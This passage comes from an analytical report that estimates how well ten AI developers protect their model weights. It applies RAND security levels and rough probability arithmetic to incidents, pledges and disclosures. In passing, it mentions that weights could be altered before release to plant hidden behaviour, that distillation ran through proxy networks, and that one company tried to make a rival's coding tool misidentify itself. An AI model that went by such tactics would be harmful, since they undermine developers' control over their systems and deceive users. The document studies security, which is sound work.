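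But a competent spy looks like any other colleague, so Coxon would probably have had the same impression of his workplaces whether or not one was there. Unless he saw something specific that he hasn't described, his answer mainly reflects how likely he already thought infiltration was. His testimony is more useful on things he could see for himself. He said that AI companies do little vetting compared with defence contractors, and he went through that vetting at both companies. This fits what Aschenbrenner wrote about OpenAI in 2024, although the two men had similar reasons to want stricter rules.

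Even if Coxon is right, a spy could steal the weights only if his job let him reach them. At the same rate of 1 in 4,300, a group of 1,000 employees with broad access would include at least one spy about 21 percent of the time, and a group of 100 about 2 percent of the time. A foreign service would try to place its people in the group with access, so the real chances would be higher. Still, the risk depends more on how many people have access than on how many spies the company employs, and Coxon's claim gives no information about access.

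### What a year without bad news is worth

Some developers in the comparison have no case in the table. This is some evidence of better security, and its strength depends on how many lapses become public. In the earlier illustrative figures, 60 percent of SL2 companies and 40 percent of SL3 companies have a lapse each year. If 90 percent of lapses become public, outsiders hear of one at 54 percent of SL2 companies and 36 percent of SL3 companies. The remaining 46 and 64 percent have no public lapse that year, so a year without one favours SL3 by 64 to 46, or 1.39 to 1.

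If only 10 percent of lapses become public, outsiders hear of one at 6 percent of SL2 companies and 4 percent of SL3 companies. A year with no public lapse is then 1.02 times as likely at an SL3 company as at an SL2 company (96 versus 94 percent). After such a year, someone who began at even odds would be 50.5 percent sure that the company was at SL3, compared with 58 percent if disclosure were frequent.

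The absence of any confirmed weight theft has the same problem. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI kept their best weights private for roughly three years up to the end of 2025, or about 12 company-years. If all four were at SL2 and each had a 10 percent chance per year of losing its weights to criminals, the chance of no theft would be 28 percent. If all four were at SL3 and the yearly chance was 1 percent, the chance of no theft would be 89 percent. A record with no known thefts would therefore be about 3.1 times as likely at SL3 as at SL2 if every theft became public, but only about 1.1 times as likely if one theft in ten did. These figures also assume that criminals keep trying.

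Thefts can also become public long after they begin. Ding began uploading files in May 2022, and the public learned of it 22 months later, in March 2024. With the same delay, a weight theft that began in June 2025 would become public in April 2027. Thefts by insiders who avoid notice for longer would take more time to surface, and state intrusions might never do so, since RAND's experts said these usually stay secret. The lack of reported thefts from the last year or two is therefore weaker evidence that none occurred than the lack of reported thefts from 2023.

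Companies differ in how much they disclose, and a company's practice can change over time. OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion from the public for more than a year, and the New York Times reported that it had not told the FBI. In 2026 it reported the recorder to the FBI and discussed the case publicly two weeks after finding the device. OpenAI's known incidents may have increased partly because it now looks harder and reports more, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean its security has got worse. Its firing of three researchers in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information is also ambiguous, since a company that leaks a lot and a company that enforces its rules strictly would both fire people.

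Differences in disclosure can even make a known lapse evidence of better security. Again suppose that the yearly chance of a lapse is 60 percent at SL2 companies and 40 percent at SL3 companies, but that SL3 companies, which watch their systems more closely, detect and disclose 90 percent of their lapses while SL2 companies disclose 50 percent. Outsiders would then hear of a lapse at 36 percent of SL3 companies and 30 percent of SL2 companies, so a known lapse would be mild evidence that a company is at SL3. With these yearly chances, this happens whenever the share of lapses disclosed by SL3 companies is more than 1.5 times the share disclosed by SL2 companies. Nobody knows whether real companies differ by that much.

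Lapses that anyone on the internet can see are less subject to this bias, because the company has little control over whether they become known. Examples are Anthropic's exposed source code, xAI's published keys, and the database DeepSeek left open in early 2025. These lapses allow a fairer comparison between companies, but some companies still get more scrutiny than others. More people search Anthropic's public pages for slips than Mistral's, and Meta published its main models for years, which gave outsiders less reason to look for other ways to get them. The lack of recent cases at Meta and Mistral should therefore barely raise an estimate of either company's security.

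## How to place Chinese developers when little is disclosed

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have published almost nothing about how they protect their model weights, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. The best-documented evidence is a database that DeepSeek left open to the internet in January 2025. Most of the rest is about promises the companies have made, limits on their employees' travel, and American accusations about how they train their models. Little of this evidence helps distinguish one security level from another.

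### What an open-weight developer still has to protect

Someone who steals an open-weight model before its release gains only the time left until it is published. If a company finishes training in March and publishes in April, a thief who takes the file in March is a month ahead of everyone else. Some models may never be released, such as a large one that a company uses only to produce training data for the smaller one it publishes.

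RAND's levels for weights don't cover the company's training code, data or research methods. These may matter more than the weights to an open-weight developer, because rivals can download the finished model but still don't know how to make the next one. An attacker who could alter the weights before release might plant hidden behaviour in a model that thousands of people then install. The SL scale covers theft but not sabotage, though many of the same access controls help against both.

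An open-weight developer can have good reasons to stay at a low security level. Suppose better security costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 percent to 1 percent. It pays for itself only if a theft would cost the company more than about $111 million ($10 million / 0.09). A company that sells access to a secret model might well lose that much, but one that plans to give the model away next month probably wouldn't. RAND's SL3 also calls for at least two dozen security people, which would be 8 percent of a 300-person start-up. So a low level at DeepSeek or Moonshot would be weak evidence that the company is careless.

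Alibaba already has more to lose from theft because it keeps some of its strongest Qwen models private. Other Chinese developers may start doing the same. In a November 2026 joint report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. If it did, a developer used to releasing its models within weeks would have weights worth protecting for years, but security designed for quick release.

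The same report gives a reason to think such a file would be valuable. In September 2026, the committees wrote, an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind the Z.ai brand, could build complete software exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The accusation comes from a committee that wants American companies to stop relying on Chinese models, and the finding comes from a competitor, but the finding suggests that many thieves would want Z.ai's next unreleased model.

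### Promises, survey answers and certificates

The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai (Zhipu) in evidence collected up to June 2026, and it did not grade Moonshot. The three companies have instead signed a Chinese AI safety pledge. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, 17 companies signed the first version in December 2024, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu among them. Neither source mentions Moonshot, but neither names all 17 signatories, so Moonshot may also have signed.

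An expanded version followed in July 2025, and Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, published it in Chinese and English. Signatories promise to appoint someone responsible for security, regularly test their infrastructure with simulated attacks, plan how to respond to incidents, and encrypt "operational data" while restricting who can read it. Model weights don't appear in the text. A company might count its weights among the "business secrets" that the encryption is meant to protect, but the sentence lists these alongside user privacy and uploaded documents, so it is probably about customers' data. The promise to simulate attacks overlaps with RAND's SL2, but it covers systems in public use and may leave out the machines where a company trains its models.

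AI Frontiers describes the Chinese pledge as closely mirroring the commitments that companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul, but the two differ on the security of weights. The Seoul text includes "robust security controls for unreleased model weights", according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at that summit (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). Its promise to secure unreleased weights puts it a little ahead of the other three. But the Seoul signatories also promised to publish a safety framework, and two years later Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it still had none.

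Z.ai was also the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey in 2026. It reported a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff, a written emergency plan with a named commander and a round-the-clock duty roster, and at least one full emergency drill in the past year. It also said it had tested how fast it could withdraw a faulty model and would notify regulators if a model proved unacceptably dangerous. These answers describe an organised company, but none of the survey's 34 questions covered how companies protect weights from theft. OpenAI described its security work in the free-text box at the end, which Z.ai left empty.

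The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and companies use it for work as different as blocking forbidden content and stopping hackers. Z.ai said its Safety Center prevents users from tricking its models into harmful answers, builds filters and does similar product work, so its ten or more staff can't count towards RAND's two dozen security people. The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with safety work by both its Qwen team and a company-wide security team. The company-wide team is more likely to be relevant, but what it does to protect Qwen's weights is unknown.

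Certificates can mislead in a similar way. Chinese law requires companies to grade their computer systems from 1 to 5 under the Multi-Level Protection Scheme. A system's grade depends on how much harm a failure or break-in would do to the public or to national security, while RAND's level depends on which attacker the system can stop. Many ordinary online services hold a level 3 certificate. A certificate also covers only the system the company submitted, which may be its chat service and not its training cluster. Anyone who reads "level 3" on a developer's website as SL3 will probably rate the company too high.

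China has a national standard for generative AI services too, and DeepSeek helped to draft it. It mostly covers training data, model behaviour and how to assess models. *Cybersecurity Technology*, the translation by Georgetown's research centre CSET, includes a note expressing doubt that anyone can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly. The Future of Life Institute looked for binding Chinese rules on containing models and controlling access to them, and found none that applied.

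The stock-market listing of Zhipu (Z.ai) is better evidence of what the company can afford than of how well it protects its models. The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations* reports that the prospectus warned investors about data-security rules, among others. But a prospectus describes financial risks to investors, so it is a poor source on who can access the company's model weights. Conventus Law reports that a later share sale raised about $4 billion. Two dozen security staff at $200,000 each would cost $4.8 million a year, or about 0.1 percent of that sum, so if Zhipu lacks such a team, the reason isn't money.

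A job advertisement could reveal more about a developer's security than its prospectus. If a developer advertised for its first engineer to control access to model weights, outsiders would learn that it took the problem seriously but hadn't solved it.

### The database DeepSeek left open

In January 2025, as DeepSeek's R1 model was becoming famous, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's defences from the outside. They found about 30 public internet addresses belonging to DeepSeek. Most were harmless, such as the chatbot and its documentation, but two had unusual open ports that led to a database with no password. The researchers found the database within minutes and could run commands on it from a web browser.

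The database held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. They included users' chat histories in plain text, secret keys, and details of how DeepSeek's internal services worked. Anyone who found the database had full control of it. Depending on its configuration, an intruder might also have been able to read other files on the same server, including passwords, and move further into the company's systems. Wiz listed the tables and looked at the logs but, for ethical reasons, did not run more intrusive commands. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database.

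Nearly everything public about the DeepSeek exposure comes from Wiz, which sells protection against this kind of mistake. Press reports such as Nolan's *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories* (2025) publicized the exposure but did not investigate it independently. Trend Micro's *What Is DeepSeek AI?* (2025) counts two databases, probably because Wiz reached the same one at two addresses. However, exaggerating would have been risky for Wiz because DeepSeek could have contradicted it.

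Wiz doesn't mention model weights in its description of the database. A company wouldn't keep weights in a log database, and nobody has shown that an intruder could have reached them from there. The timing also limits what a thief could have gained. DeepSeek published R1's weights on 20 January, nine days before Wiz published its findings, so by then anyone could download the company's best model. If the database was already open in the two weeks before the release, an intruder might have used it to look for a model that was still secret. The first log entry dates from that period, but it doesn't show that the database was open then, because a company can collect logs for a while before exposing them.

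The exposure is good evidence about the general standard of DeepSeek's security at the time. Even RAND's weakest attacker, an amateur with up to $1,000, could have found this database. A commentator in Communications of the ACM's *AI and Cybersecurity* also began a list of possible intruders with "unsophisticated hobbyists". Suppose that in a given year 20 percent of SL1 companies and 5 percent of SL2 companies leave something this sensitive open without a password. Someone who had thought the two levels equally likely should then be 80 percent confident that DeepSeek was at SL1. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones of this kind, but a ratio of 4 seems fair for a mistake this basic, compared with 3 for xAI's published key.

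Two things weaken the evidence. DeepSeek was growing extraordinarily fast that month, and a database set up in a hurry may not resemble the systems where the company trains its models. The exposure is also almost two years old. If there is an even chance that DeepSeek has since improved its security enough that the mistake no longer matters, the 80 percent falls to 65 percent (halfway between 80 and 50).

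Trend Micro also mentions a large-scale attack on DeepSeek a week after its launch. Sudden fame attracts attacks meant to knock a service offline, which require no access to files, so this attack is weak evidence about the risk of theft.

### Silence and state involvement

An outsider could misjudge these companies by treating their silence as a sign of weak security or the state's interest in them as a sign of strong security.

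Silence about security is weaker evidence of poor protection in China, because almost every company there is silent. American and European developers have legal reasons to publish. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, the EU's rules also encourage publication, and the Future of Life Institute linked several recent Western frameworks to approaching legal deadlines. If 50 percent of American developers at SL1 and 10 percent of those at SL3 published nothing about their security, silence would be five times as probable at SL1 and would move even odds between the two levels to 83:17 in favor of SL1. If the figures for Chinese developers were 95 and 90 percent, silence would be only 1.06 times as probable at SL1, and even odds would become 51:49. Anyone who applied the American ratio to a Chinese company would then rate its security far too low.

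The clean records of Moonshot and Z.ai call for the same caution. A Chinese company whose weights were stolen would have little reason to say so publicly. Criminals also have little reason to spend $1 million stealing a model when they can download a similar one for free.

Signs of state involvement come mainly from reports about travel restrictions. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* reports that DeepSeek employees handed in their passports and that officials in Zhejiang province screened investors before they could meet the company's management. Outsiders did not know whether the company or the authorities had ordered the travel limits. NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports* cites three unnamed sources who said the purpose was to protect trade secrets or even state secrets. Later, Information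 Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reported that key people at DeepSeek and Alibaba needed official approval to go abroad. By May 2026 the limits had reached other private AI companies, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. All four articles rest on unnamed people, and the last two both rely on Bloomberg, so together they amount to perhaps two independent sources.

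If the reports are right, the travel limits protect what researchers know better than they protect files. A researcher who stays in Hangzhou can't meet a rival in San Francisco to explain a training method, but he can still upload a file. The limits do make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to recruit him in person, and a thief who can't leave the country has less chance to use the money. This helps somewhat against insiders, but it doesn't replace SL3's ban on reading the weights file directly.

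The travel limits are also weak evidence of differences in security between companies. Information Age reports that officials chose whom to restrict by the strategic importance of their work. If so, a company with important researchers would face the limits however well it protected its servers, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

State money may not improve security either. The two House committees wrote that leading Chinese developers depend on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. A company with such backing could ask for help from people who protect government networks, and perhaps some do. But investors usually want models and market share, and none of this support has to go into security. Subsidised computing may even make weights easier to steal if it means training in data centres that somebody else runs. Zhipu is also on the US Commerce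 Department's Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology. This may keep it from buying some of the chips and software that Western companies use to encrypt models while they run, though Chinese suppliers may offer substitutes.

The travel limits are consistent with the start of the state-led project that Dean forecast, but also with the state only wanting to keep its researchers at home.

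### What the distillation advisory is evidence of

The most detailed official accusation against these companies is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory issued by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies, including all four in this comparison, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say that DeepSeek did this for R1 and V3, that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, that Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen, and that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and a Claude Opus model by mid-2026.

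According to the agencies, the companies got these answers by sending requests through ordinary customer access, cloud providers and resellers, and through a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations" that hide where a request comes from. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions, and software switched to another route when an American company blocked one. None of this required breaking into a server. The Communications of the ACM noted that OpenAI did not accuse DeepSeek of a breach when it told NBC News in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have distilled its models.

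Distillation gives almost no information about how hard Moonshot's or Z.ai's own weights are to steal. A company that is very good at hiding its traffic from Anthropic can still keep its own files on a badly protected server, and so can a company that distills nothing. Distillation doesn't measure the American companies' weight security either, because competitors could still train on the outputs of an SL5 developer that sold access to its model.

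The advisory bears on the subject indirectly. If much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American models, an American rival has less to gain by stealing it. How the agencies know is also relevant. Most of their details could come from the American companies' own records of accounts and requests, including an attempt by MiniMax, another of the six, to make Anthropic's programming tool identify itself as a MiniMax product. The link between data from one Claude model and the training of one Kimi model is harder to see from the American side. The agencies may have inferred it from dates or from how Kimi K3 behaves, or they may have had a source inside Moonshot. An inside source would show that Moonshot can't keep its secrets from American intelligence, which would rule out SL5 but no lower level.

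The details of the agencies' account need some care. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August.

### Who would attack a Chinese developer

RAND's scale does not depend on the attacker's nationality, so SL3 means the same for a developer in Beijing as for one in San Francisco. Above SL3, the likely attackers differ. The strongest intelligence service that might target Anthropic or OpenAI is probably Chinese, while the strongest that might target DeepSeek or Z.ai is probably American. The NSA is one of the few organisations that could run an OC5 operation.

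American agencies have less reason to steal weights, because American models are generally stronger and most Chinese ones become public anyway. But they have good reason to find out what an unreleased model can do, who is using it and how the company trained it. The House committees' report has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force, and the Future of Life Institute notes that Z.ai and Alibaba deny US allegations of military ties. An agency investigating such ties would want documents and messages more than weights, although it might take the weights too if it could reach them.

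The security gap compares only protection, so a Chinese developer can rank below an American one and still be less likely to lose its weights.

RAND's levels also leave out the Chinese state, which could simply ask a company for its weights.

### A defensible range for each company

A starting estimate of a Chinese start-up's security level has to come from outsiders' views of similar companies. Dean put the leading American developers at SL2 at the end of 2024, and Thiergart thought some unnamed labs were well below the SL2 to SL3 range. A start-up that releases its main models openly has less reason to spend on security than either group, so a 40 percent chance of SL1 or lower, 50 percent of SL2 and 10 percent of SL3 or higher seems reasonable. The chance of SL3 or higher allows for a small company that lets very few people access its unreleased model, or one that has had undisclosed help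 from the state.

Moonshot stays at those odds because no public evidence separates it from a typical start-up. The distillation advisory names it along with the other three, but that hardly counts as evidence of a difference.

DeepSeek left a database open, which makes a lower security level more likely. If 20 percent of SL1 companies, 5 percent of SL2 companies and 2 percent of SL3 companies make such a mistake in a year, DeepSeek's probabilities become 75 percent for SL1, 23 percent for SL2 and 2 percent for SL3. With an even chance that the mistake no longer reflects its security, they become 57, 37 and 6 percent.

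Z.ai's survey answers slightly raise its estimated security level. Because the company is describing itself, its report of an organised emergency plan is perhaps only 1.5 times as probable at SL2 or above as at SL1, which makes the odds about 31, 58 and 11. The Seoul promise and the $4 billion are also evidence of better security, but too weak to change the figures much.

Alibaba needs different starting odds. It runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, which involves protecting other companies' data, and it can serve its private Qwen models from its own data centres, so it may not have to send copies to partners. Dean gave Google the benefit of the doubt for similar reasons. But the Lapsus$ break-ins showed that a company with a large security department can still fall short of SL3, and Alibaba has published no verifiable claims about the security of its weights.

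| Developer | SL1 or lower | SL2 | SL3 or higher | Defensible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 15% | 60% | 25% | SL2 to SL3 |
| Z.ai | 30% | 60% | 10% | SL1 to SL2, more likely SL2 |
| Moonshot | 40% | 50% | 10% | SL1 to SL2 |
| DeepSeek | 55% | 40% | 5% | SL1 to SL2, more likely SL1 |

The table rounds the figures to the nearest 5 percent or so. Alibaba's row is a judgement with no calculation behind it, and the other three depend on starting odds that a well-informed person could shift by 15 points either way. The order of the four companies is a little more certain than the numbers, but Moonshot could easily rank anywhere among them.

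If a company publishes every model within weeks, its strongest private model changes several times a year, and the number of people who can access it may change as often. If DeepSeek or Moonshot began keeping its best model private, it would have a reason to improve its security, and the odds given here would soon be out of date.

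## How wide the gap is: one level or several

The four Chinese developers already have a probability for each security level. Once the six Western developers have these probabilities too, subtracting the worst developer's level from the best developer's level gives an estimate of the gap. News from 2026 about OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI changes some of the probabilities that the older expert estimates suggest.

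### A probability for each developer

Outside estimates put OpenAI's security between SL2 and SL3, which might translate into a 5 percent chance of SL1, 50 percent of SL2 and 45 percent of SL3. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that in July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and some internal systems, including the repository where OpenAI kept most of its code. OpenAI says the repository doesn't contain its model weights. Suppose that in a given year a small outside team gets this far at 30 percent of SL1 companies, 20 percent of SL2 companies and 10 percent of SL3 companies. Given the breach, OpenAI's chances become roughly 10 percent for SL1, 60 percent for SL2 and 30 percent for SL3. These figures may slightly understate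 its current security, because one of the newspaper's sources said that a senior executive moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work in August.

Anthropic claims to stop most criminals but not insiders with access, so its level depends on how strictly one reads the insider requirement in RAND's SL3. The Indian Express reports that a start-up, Cathedral Systems, said in late October that it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic's spokesperson described the exposed data as business contacts and basic account records. Access to a chat system is weak evidence about how well the weights are protected, so a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favour of SL2 seems enough. That would move odds of 45:55 between SL2 and SL3 to about even. Anthropic's own admissions make SL4 very unlikely.

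Google DeepMind's odds rest mostly on Google's reputation. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that most people look to Google as one of the leaders in security, although she also described the engineer who took its files. DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 is hard to test because its levels follow RAND's goals and principles rather than RAND's lists of concrete measures, as DeepMind explains in a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A 15 percent chance of SL4 is generous, but DeepMind may do more than it publishes, and it might be one of the advanced labs that Thiergart thought were starting on SL4.

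Meta gets the same odds as Alibaba because both are large technology companies with experienced security staff, and neither has made a verifiable claim about the security of its weights. Mistral gets slightly higher odds than Moonshot because it reserves some of its strongest models for paying customers and so has more to lose.

The new evidence on xAI is mixed. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), a security researcher found that the company's coding tool was uploading far more of its customers' code than it needed. Senator Warren's office (2026) cited reports that a classified National Security Agency review had found security concerns with xAI's Grok that other models didn't have. The post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* adds that on the day xAI claimed it could stop a motivated thief, the press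 reported that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations. These reports concern products or the model's behaviour, not how xAI stores weights. In the company's favour, NDTV reports that Jacob Coxon counted SpaceXAI among the defence contractors that face strict background checks and limits on hiring foreigners. Coxon worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he probably knows less about xAI, but such rules would help against insiders.

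| Developer | SL1 or lower | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 40% | 45% | 15% | 2.75 |
| Anthropic | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0% | 2.2 |
| Meta | 15% | 60% | 25% | 0% | 2.1 |
| Alibaba | 15% | 60% | 25% | 0% | 2.1 |
| xAI | 30% | 55% | 15% | 0% | 1.85 |
| Mistral | 35% | 50% | 15% | 0% | 1.8 |
| Z.ai | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0% | 1.8 |
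| Moonshot | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek | 55% | 40% | 5% | 0% | 1.5 |

These are judgements, and a well-informed person could shift most of them by 15 points. The averages also treat the levels as evenly spaced, though they aren't. For the four Chinese developers, the SL3 column includes the small chance of anything higher.

### From ten developers to one gap

The best-protected Western developer is Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI, but outsiders don't know which. The chance that all three are at SL2 or lower is 14 percent if the errors in their rows are independent (0.40 × 0.50 × 0.70) and 40 percent if the errors are perfectly correlated. Taking 25 percent as a value between the two, and 15 percent as DeepMind's chance of SL4, leaves 60 percent for SL3. Mistral's odds, the lowest of the six, serve as the estimate for the worst-protected Western developer.

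If the errors in the estimates for the best- and worst-protected developers are independent, the probability of each combination of levels is the product of the two levels' probabilities.

| | Worst at SL1 (35%) | Worst at SL2 (50%) | Worst at SL3 (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at SL2 (25%) | one level, 8.75% | no gap, 12.5% | reversed, 3.75% |
| Best at SL3 (60%) | two levels, 21% | one level, 30% | no gap, 9% |
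| Best at SL4 (15%) | three levels, 5.25% | two levels, 7.5% | one level, 2.25% |

Adding up the matching cells gives a 25 percent chance of no gap or a reversed one, 41 percent of one level, 29 percent of two and 5 percent of three. A reversed gap means that the developer the outsider judged worst is actually better protected than the one judged best. The mean gap is 1.1 levels, the difference between the two developers' average levels of 2.9 and 1.8.

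A gap of one level is most likely, but its probability is below 50%. The probability of a gap of two or more levels is about 34%. Of that, 21 points come from the best-protected developer being at SL3 and the worst-protected at SL1, and the other 13 require a developer at SL4.

The estimated gap is sensitive to how secure the worst developer is. If that developer is half a level better than assumed, perhaps because it keeps its one private model on a few machines that hardly anyone can reach, the mean gap falls to 0.6 levels. No gap or a reversed one (46 percent) then becomes more likely than a one-level gap (35 percent). This calculation moves half of the probability at each level up by one, which gives 17.5 percent for SL1, 42.5 for SL2, 32.5 for SL3 and 7.5 for SL4. The SL4 figure is implausible and comes only from the method.

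Errors shared across developers don't change the mean gap, but they do change how uncertain it is. An outsider who has misunderstood how hard SL3 is will misjudge every developer in the same direction. If all errors are shared, the worst developer is at the low end of its range exactly when the best one is. In the lowest 25 percent of cases, the best developer is at SL2 and the worst at SL1. In the next 10 percent they are at SL3 and SL1, in the next 50 percent at SL3 and SL2, and in the top 15 percent at SL4 and SL3. The gap is then one level with 90 percent probability and two levels with 10 percent.

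Errors can also run in opposite directions. An outsider who takes a long list of published controls as proof of good security will overrate companies that publish and underrate those that don't. If the errors were perfectly opposed, the chance of a three-level gap would rise to 15 percent.

| Assumption | None or reversed | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 25% | 41% | 29% | 5% | 1.1 |
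| Worst developer half a level higher | 46% | 35% | 17% | 3% | 0.6 |
| Fully shared errors | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 1.1 |
| Fully opposed errors | 25% | 40% | 20% | 15% | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek as the worst developer | 14% | 39% | 39% | 8% | 1.4 |

One row adds up to 101 because of rounding. The errors are probably partly shared, because most of the Western rows rely on the same few experts and the same RAND definitions. Weighting the independent and fully shared cases equally gives about a 13 percent chance of no gap, 66 percent of a one-level gap, 19 percent of two levels and 3 percent of three.

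### Why the highest and lowest ratings mislead

Rating every developer and subtracting the lowest rating from the highest would be simpler, but it usually overstates the gap. Suppose nine developers have identical security and each is rated once, with a standard error of half a level, so that about two-thirds of the ratings fall within half a level of the truth. Some ratings will be too high and others too low by chance, and the difference between the highest and lowest will be due entirely to rating error.

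Nine equally secure developers can appear to have different levels of security because of rating errors. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard error of 0.5 levels, the highest rating is on average 1.485 standard errors too high, and the lowest is as much too low. The two developers then appear about 1.5 levels apart (2 × 1.485 × 0.5). This apparent gap grows with the number of developers, averaging 0.6 levels for two, 1.3 for six and 1.5 for ten. Only errors that differ between developers cause it, so if the errors had a correlation of 0.6, the apparent gap among nine would shrink to about 0.9.

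Developers do differ, so correcting the gap means estimating how much of the spread in their ratings is noise. For example, nine ratings that span 2.1 levels would typically have a standard deviation of about 0.71 and a variance of 0.5. If each rating has a standard error of half a level, noise contributes a variance of 0.25, which is half the total. The real range is then about 1.5 levels. If a developer is rated one level above the average, the best estimate of its true position is only half a level above.

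Ratings are less noisy when more people rate each company. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute scored nine companies on general safety, from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.33 for Mistral on a scale where an A is worth 4. Seven reviewers contributed to each score. If each reviewer were typically wrong by half a point, independently of the others, the averages would be wrong by about 0.2, and noise alone would spread nine equally safe companies over less than 0.6 points. Most of the 2.33-point spread therefore looks real, but the 0.01-point difference between Z.ai and Alibaba is too small to rank them. No such panel has rated weight security. Anthropic and OpenAI have each received perhaps three individual ratings, and six of the ten developers have received almost none.

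The probabilities in the table of ten developers suffer less from this problem, because each row started from what is normal for similar companies. They invite the opposite mistake, because when several developers are each quite likely to be weak, the weakest is probably weaker than any single row suggests. DeepSeek alone has a 55 percent chance of being at SL1 or lower. The chance that at least one of the ten is there is also 55 percent if the errors are fully shared, but 94 percent if they are independent. If that chance is 75 percent, and the weakest developer is otherwise at SL2, the mean gap between the best and worst of the ten is 1.65 levels, and the chance of a gap of two levels or more is 60 percent.

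An outsider who has to name the best- and worst-protected developers should expect a gap of a little over one level between them. The gap between the actual best and worst is probably closer to one and a half levels, but an outsider can't tell which developer is the worst protected.

### The case for about one level

Most published estimates put companies at SL2 or SL3. Developers could plausibly cluster there because they improve security while it is easy and stop when it would change how they work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote about research secrets, but their account of how burdensome each level is also applies to model weights. The measures at their two lowest levels are ordinary good practice and impose little burden. Those at level 3 take real work, but a company can adopt them without changing beyond recognition. At levels 4 and 5, a company would need isolated facilities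 and vetting to government standards, and might have to restrict its researchers' travel. Some of this may be impossible without the state's help.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) states flatly that no company was meeting SL3. If that was right, and every developer had at least the basic protections of SL1, the gap could not have exceeded one level. However, the paper gives no evidence for the claim, and its main subject is how governments should regulate AI.

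Dean expected the leading projects in both countries to reach SL3 in 2026. He thought the main obstacle was restricting the fast internet connections that leave data centres. He expected American companies to gain a reason to do this once their models could speed up AI research, and China to do it out of fear of American sabotage. If he was right, the strongest Chinese developer may have closed much of the gap, though no public evidence confirms it.

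This view relies on estimates that mostly describe typical or leading companies, but the gap depends on the exceptions. Bearman's single rating for the whole industry would be reasonable even if two companies were far below it, and Thiergart thought that some were.

### The case for two or three levels

Thiergart's talk remains the best support for a wide gap because she described both ends, with a few labs perhaps starting on SL4 and others far below the rest. Other evidence fits her account. DeepSeek left a database open, which was a mistake at the level of SL1, and The Attack Surface reported signs that OpenAI, like Anthropic, was taking some steps towards SL4.

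Attackers' tools may also be widening the security gap between companies. The same article reports that the average time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A company that took a month to install a security update was usually safe in 2022, but is now exposed for most of that month. A company that updates within hours has lost much less protection, and it is more likely to be a large company with a big security team.

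A three-level gap is doubtful because it requires a developer at SL4, and a few SL4 measures don't put a company at that level. The break-ins that The Indian Express described make SL4 look more distant. If three researchers with a commercial AI model could get into some of OpenAI's internal systems in July, a state team of a hundred with a year to spend would probably get further. If SL4 is ruled out, the best Western developer would have a 25 percent chance of being at SL2 and a 75 percent chance of being at SL3. A three-level gap would then be impossible, but a two-level gap would still have a 26 percent chance.

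A two-level gap is therefore the more defensible claim, but it depends on at least one developer being at SL1, and nobody has shown that any particular developer is. Thiergart named no one, DeepSeek's exposure is almost two years old, and xAI's lapses involved keys and customer data. Given ten uncertain companies, at least one is probably at SL1. The arithmetic behind that inference is sound, but the result is only as reliable as the estimates for each company.

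### Whether the gap matters against a state

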